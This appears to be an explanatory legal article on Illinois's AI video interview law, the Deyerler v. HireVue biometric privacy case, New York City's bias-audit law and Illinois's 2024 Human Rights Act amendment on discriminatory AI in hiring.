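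On January 27, 2022, Kristen Deyerler sued HireVue in Cook County, seeking to represent thousands of people it had interviewed in Illinois. She alleged that HireVue had collected her facial data without written permission when she interviewed for a job on its platform. Law360's *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022) lists the case as being in federal court from March 10. Five more Illinois residents later joined as plaintiffs.

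HireVue asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the Act had displaced BIPA. Illinois courts generally apply the more specific of two conflicting statutes. HireVue argued that the Act dealt specifically with AI analysis of applicants' videos and had its own rules on consent, retention and disclosure, so applicants could not bring BIPA claims over the same interviews. If the court had agreed, the plaintiffs would have lost their claims under BIPA, which expressly provides for damages, and been left with the Act, which states no remedy and puts almost all its duties on employers, not on HireVue.

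Judge Jeremy C. Daniel of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* on February 26, 2024. He held that HireVue had wrongly assumed the two laws conflicted, when both could apply at the same time. Nothing in the Act suggested that the legislature meant to repeal any part of BIPA or limit the right to sue under it. His reading is the better one, because a company can comply with both laws. For example, it can use a written form to explain the software and obtain a release for face scans, and its published retention policy can allow for deletion on request. The judge cited no earlier decision interpreting the Act.

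HireVue's other arguments had mixed results:

- **Jurisdiction:** HireVue, based in Utah, said Illinois was the wrong place to sue it. The judge disagreed, because it had knowingly sold its software to a Chicago health insurer that used it to interview one of the plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe.
- **Biometric data:** HireVue denied collecting any. The judge held that the plaintiffs' allegation that it collected their facial geometry was enough for the case to continue.
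- **Location and exemption:** HireVue argued that the relevant conduct took place outside Illinois, and that its work for health insurers brought it within BIPA's exemption for financial institutions. The judge left both questions for later.
- **Profit:** HireVue won this point. The plaintiffs had alleged that it made money from its software, not from their biometric data itself, and had not explained how this harmed them.

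The claims about HireVue's retention policy, its collection of data without consent and its disclosure of data to storage companies went forward.

At this stage of a case a judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the ruling did not establish that HireVue had scanned anyone's face. HireVue's former product chief had stated in a court declaration that only Ellithorpe's interview used the AI assessments. The judge considered that statement on the question of jurisdiction but had to ignore it when deciding whether the plaintiffs had stated valid claims. The ruling on displacement is more secure because it depends on the wording of two statutes rather than disputed facts, but it doesn't bind other judges, and the Illinois Supreme Court could read the laws differently. The ruling did not decide whether any employer had violated the Act, since the plaintiffs had not sued under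 it.

The plaintiffs later amended their complaint again, and in about November 2025 the judge denied HireVue's motion to dismiss that version too. Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported that the three remaining plaintiffs and HireVue had jointly filed for dismissal on January 20, 2026. The joint filing alone does not show whether the parties settled privately or the plaintiffs gave up. The case ended after almost four years without a court deciding whether HireVue broke the law.

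### The money at stake

Under BIPA, a person can recover either her actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The fixed sum is $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, and she can claim it without calculating her losses. For a class of 5,000 applicants, the fixed sums would total between $5 million and $25 million.

Potential damages used to be even larger because plaintiffs could seek them for every scan. A 2024 amendment, quoted in Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, allows each person "at most, one recovery" when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. On April 1, 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois applied that limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, as Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* explains. *Deyerler* was also pending when the amendment passed,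 but it ended ten weeks before the ruling.

BIPA also may not cover some newer interview software. It covers faces and voiceprints, but an assessment that scores only the transcript of an applicant's answers might collect neither, while still falling under the Act. The exemption HireVue tried to use may now protect more vendors. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 appeals ruling that BIPA did not apply to a contractor supplying voice identification to a financial firm. A vendor that analyzes interviews for a bank could cite that ruling against a BIPA claim. The Act would still require the bank to give applicants notice and an explanation and to request their consent, but applicants would have no express right to sue if the bank did not comply.

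## Later hiring laws and the Act's influence

Maryland's rule on facial recognition in job interviews took effect on October 1, 2020, nine months after the Act. Employers may not use a facial recognition service to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The waiver must state that the applicant consents and whether she has read the waiver. The rule sets no specific penalty.

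Maryland is stricter than Illinois about the form of consent, and its rule covers both live and recorded interviews. But the rule only concerns faces, so employers don't need a waiver to use software that scores only words and voice. HireVue had stopped putting facial analysis into new assessments about seven months before the rule began. Maryland's rule also doesn't require employers to explain the software or delete anything.

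### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a test of the software itself, which neither state had required. The city enacted the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the department's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. These tools can include programs that rank résumés or score recorded video interviews.

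An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, whereas the Act sets no minimum notice period. However, New York employers don't need the candidate's consent. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

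The bias audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio of selection rates as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although the employer may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

As with the four-fifths rule, a good ratio doesn't show that the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an AI interview app and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency after answering only in German. An app that made this mistake equally often for every group could pass a bias audit.

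### How many New York employers complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law, which gives employers a lot of discretion to decide this. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in violation, a state Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The same discretion may explain why nearly all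 the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His office reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

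The 17 instances are only "potential" violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. Still, the gap between 17 and one is hard to attribute to employers' discretion, because the comptroller's staff and the city were applying the same law. New York's results are better than Illinois's empty reports in one respect, since at least some employers published numbers. Under both laws, though, whether anyone sees the data depends on the employer's own view of how much it relies on software.

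### The 2024 Human Rights Act amendment

Illinois took a different approach in House Bill 3773, which made certain uses of AI a civil rights violation, whether or not a person reviews the software's output. Pritzker signed the bill on August 9, 2024, exactly five years after signing the Act, and the bill took effect on January 1, 2026.

Andrade filed the bill in February 2023 as a new version of the data analytics bill held in 2019, but little of the original text survived. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*, his draft would have barred employers from rejecting applicants by race, or by zip code used as a proxy for race, and also covered credit decisions. The House passed a revised version 106-0, with one member voting present.

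In May 2024 the Senate replaced the bill's entire text. Its version dropped the credit provisions, kept a rule on zip codes, and added a notice requirement and a general ban on discriminatory AI. The Senate passed it 57-0, and the House accepted the changes 100-15. Opposition in the House appeared only after the Senate had broadened the employment rules, though the vote count doesn't show why members voted no.

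According to a press release from the Illinois House Democrats, the bill would ban the use of neighborhoods, websites visited and music preferences in employment or credit applications. The enacted version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, does not regulate credit and names only zip codes.

An employer may not use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class such as race, sex, age or disability. The ban covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. An applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

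The amendment doesn't specify how large a disparity must be to count as discrimination, or whether an employer can defend a tool by showing that it predicts job performance, as federal law allows. The provision bans discrimination, and a court could well decide that a disparity justified by the needs of the job isn't discrimination, so it may not be the "blanket ban" described in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. A separate bill to write disparate impact standards into the Human Rights Act was awaiting Pritzker's signature in July 2026, according to Miletich's *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature*.

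Employers don't have to test their tools. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* notes that the amendment prescribes no steps for preventing discriminatory outcomes. A careful employer would run something like New York's bias audit anyway, because it is liable for discriminatory outcomes even if it hasn't measured them.

Employers may not use AI "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". In a segregated city like Chicago, an applicant's zip code can reveal a lot about her likely race. Software that rejects people from certain zip codes because of who lives there clearly violates the rule. Software that uses zip codes to estimate a commute is a harder case, since the employer can say the code stands in for distance. But if the commute filter mostly removes Black applicants, those applicants could rely on the ban on discriminatory effects instead.

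An employer must notify "an employee" that it is using AI "for the purposes described" in the ban. Both phrases are unclear. The Human Rights Act's definition of "employee" lists people who work for pay, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, but not ordinary job applicants. Law firm Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) and the compliance company J. J. Keller both tell employers that they must notify applicants. That reading is more sensible, because a notice duty that covers "recruitment" and "hiring" would do little if it excluded everyone being recruited. But an employer that notified only its current staff could cite the Act's text in its defense.

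The "purposes" in the second phrase are better understood as the employment decisions on the list. The phrase can also be read to require notice only when an employer uses AI to discriminate. NFIB (2025), a small-business lobby group, described the duty roughly this way, as applying when employers use AI "for the purpose of discrimination". Few employers would send such a notice, so this reading would make the duty almost useless.

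House Bill 3773 differs most sharply from the Act in enforcement. The bill has no enforcement scheme of its own, but it amends the Human Rights Act, which SHRM explains people can enforce by filing a charge with the state or a civil complaint in an Illinois circuit court. The amendment gives applicants rejected by biased software the kind of claim that Rep. Flowers thought they lacked in 2019, though they still have to find the evidence.

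### One interview under both laws

The amendment did not replace the Act. Suppose a Chicago insurer uses recorded video interviews to hire a claims adjuster in autumn 2026, and a vendor's software scores the answers.

| Step | The Act | The 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Software sorts résumés before interviews | Does not apply | Notice; no discriminatory effect |
| Insurer invites an applicant to record | Notice, explanation and consent first | Notice, but no explanation or consent |
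| Vendor scores the recording | Insurer may share the video for this purpose | Insurer is liable if the scoring has a discriminatory effect |
| Recruiter reviews every score | Reporting duty probably falls away | Nothing changes |
| Applicant asks for deletion | Insurer has 30 days | No right to deletion |
| Applicant wants to enforce her rights | No express right to sue | Charge or civil complaint |

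One email before the interview could satisfy both notice duties if it also explained the software and asked for consent. A notice that met only the amendment's requirements would not satisfy the Act.

The amendment also applies to interviews that the Act does not cover, such as a phone call with an AI interviewer. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Automatic transcription fits that definition, although the Act probably does not apply to it when a person reads the transcript.

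### The withdrawn rules

The amendment requires the Illinois Department of Human Rights to write rules on when and how employers must give notice. The department published a draft on May 15, 2026, that would have settled most of the doubts about this duty. The *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (Illinois Department of Human Rights, 2026) would have required employers to notify "prospective employees" in the job posting, whether or not their AI discriminated. It defined "use" as any instance in which the software's output "influences or facilitates" a decision, so employers would have had to give notice even if a recruiter reviewed the output.

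The notice would have listed the product, its developer and vendor, the decision it influenced and the categories of personal data it collected. It would also have included a contact for questions and instructions for requesting a disability accommodation. This is much more specific than the Act's reference to "general types of characteristics".

The draft listed analysis of "facial expression, word choice, or voice" in online interviews as a use that generally requires notice. Under the draft, giving this notice would not excuse an employer from complying with the Act. The draft did not resolve a conflict between the department's record-keeping rules and the Act's deletion requirement. The existing rules require employers to keep materials submitted by applicants for one year, and the draft would have extended that to three. A recorded interview could easily count as such material, but the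 Act requires an employer to delete it within 30 days of a request. A statute normally prevails over an agency's rule, so the employer probably must still delete the recording, at least until the applicant files a charge and the recording becomes evidence.

On June 2, the department withdrew the draft and canceled a public hearing planned for June 10. According to Seyfarth, the department cited the need to work with other state agencies and gave no new timetable. The statute's duties remain in force, but the withdrawal left employers without official rules on the timing, form or content of the notice.

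### Did other lawmakers follow the Act?

Maryland and New York City regulated hiring software after Illinois did, but the order of events doesn't show that they borrowed from the Act, which was predicted in 2019 to become a template for other states. Maryland's rule also requires consent before an interview, but it covers facial templates and requires a signed waiver, neither of which appears in the Act. New York City's law also requires notice, but its main requirement is an audit, which the Act doesn't require.

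The broader AI law that Pritzker signed in July 2026 is a clearer example of documented borrowing, though in that case Illinois followed other states. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois modeled the law on similar legislation in California and New York.

The Act's influence is easiest to trace within Illinois. Andrade sponsored both hiring laws, and the department's draft rules mentioned the Act by name. But the amendment's central idea, liability for discriminatory effects, comes from civil rights law, not the Act.

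Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, recounts that the first draft of the EU's AI Act required little more than notice and data protection for software said to recognize emotions. Campaigners argued that such rules risked legitimizing a practice with almost no scientific basis, and the final law banned emotion recognition at work. Flowers had made a similar objection to Andrade's bill in 2019. Sharma found that the few American state and local laws on software that predicts job fit offered "extremely limited protections", such as notice and bias audits.

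### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99-1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois and other states were still pursuing AI regulation.

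An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Act would lose its force only if Congress overrode it or a court struck it down. A federal law aimed at AI-specific state rules could well override the Act, because it applies only when an employer uses AI. The Human Rights Act's older ban on discrimination in hiring would be safer, since it covers both human and automated decisions.

Illinois added the reporting duty to the Act in 2021 but has left the section on notice, explanation and consent as it was.
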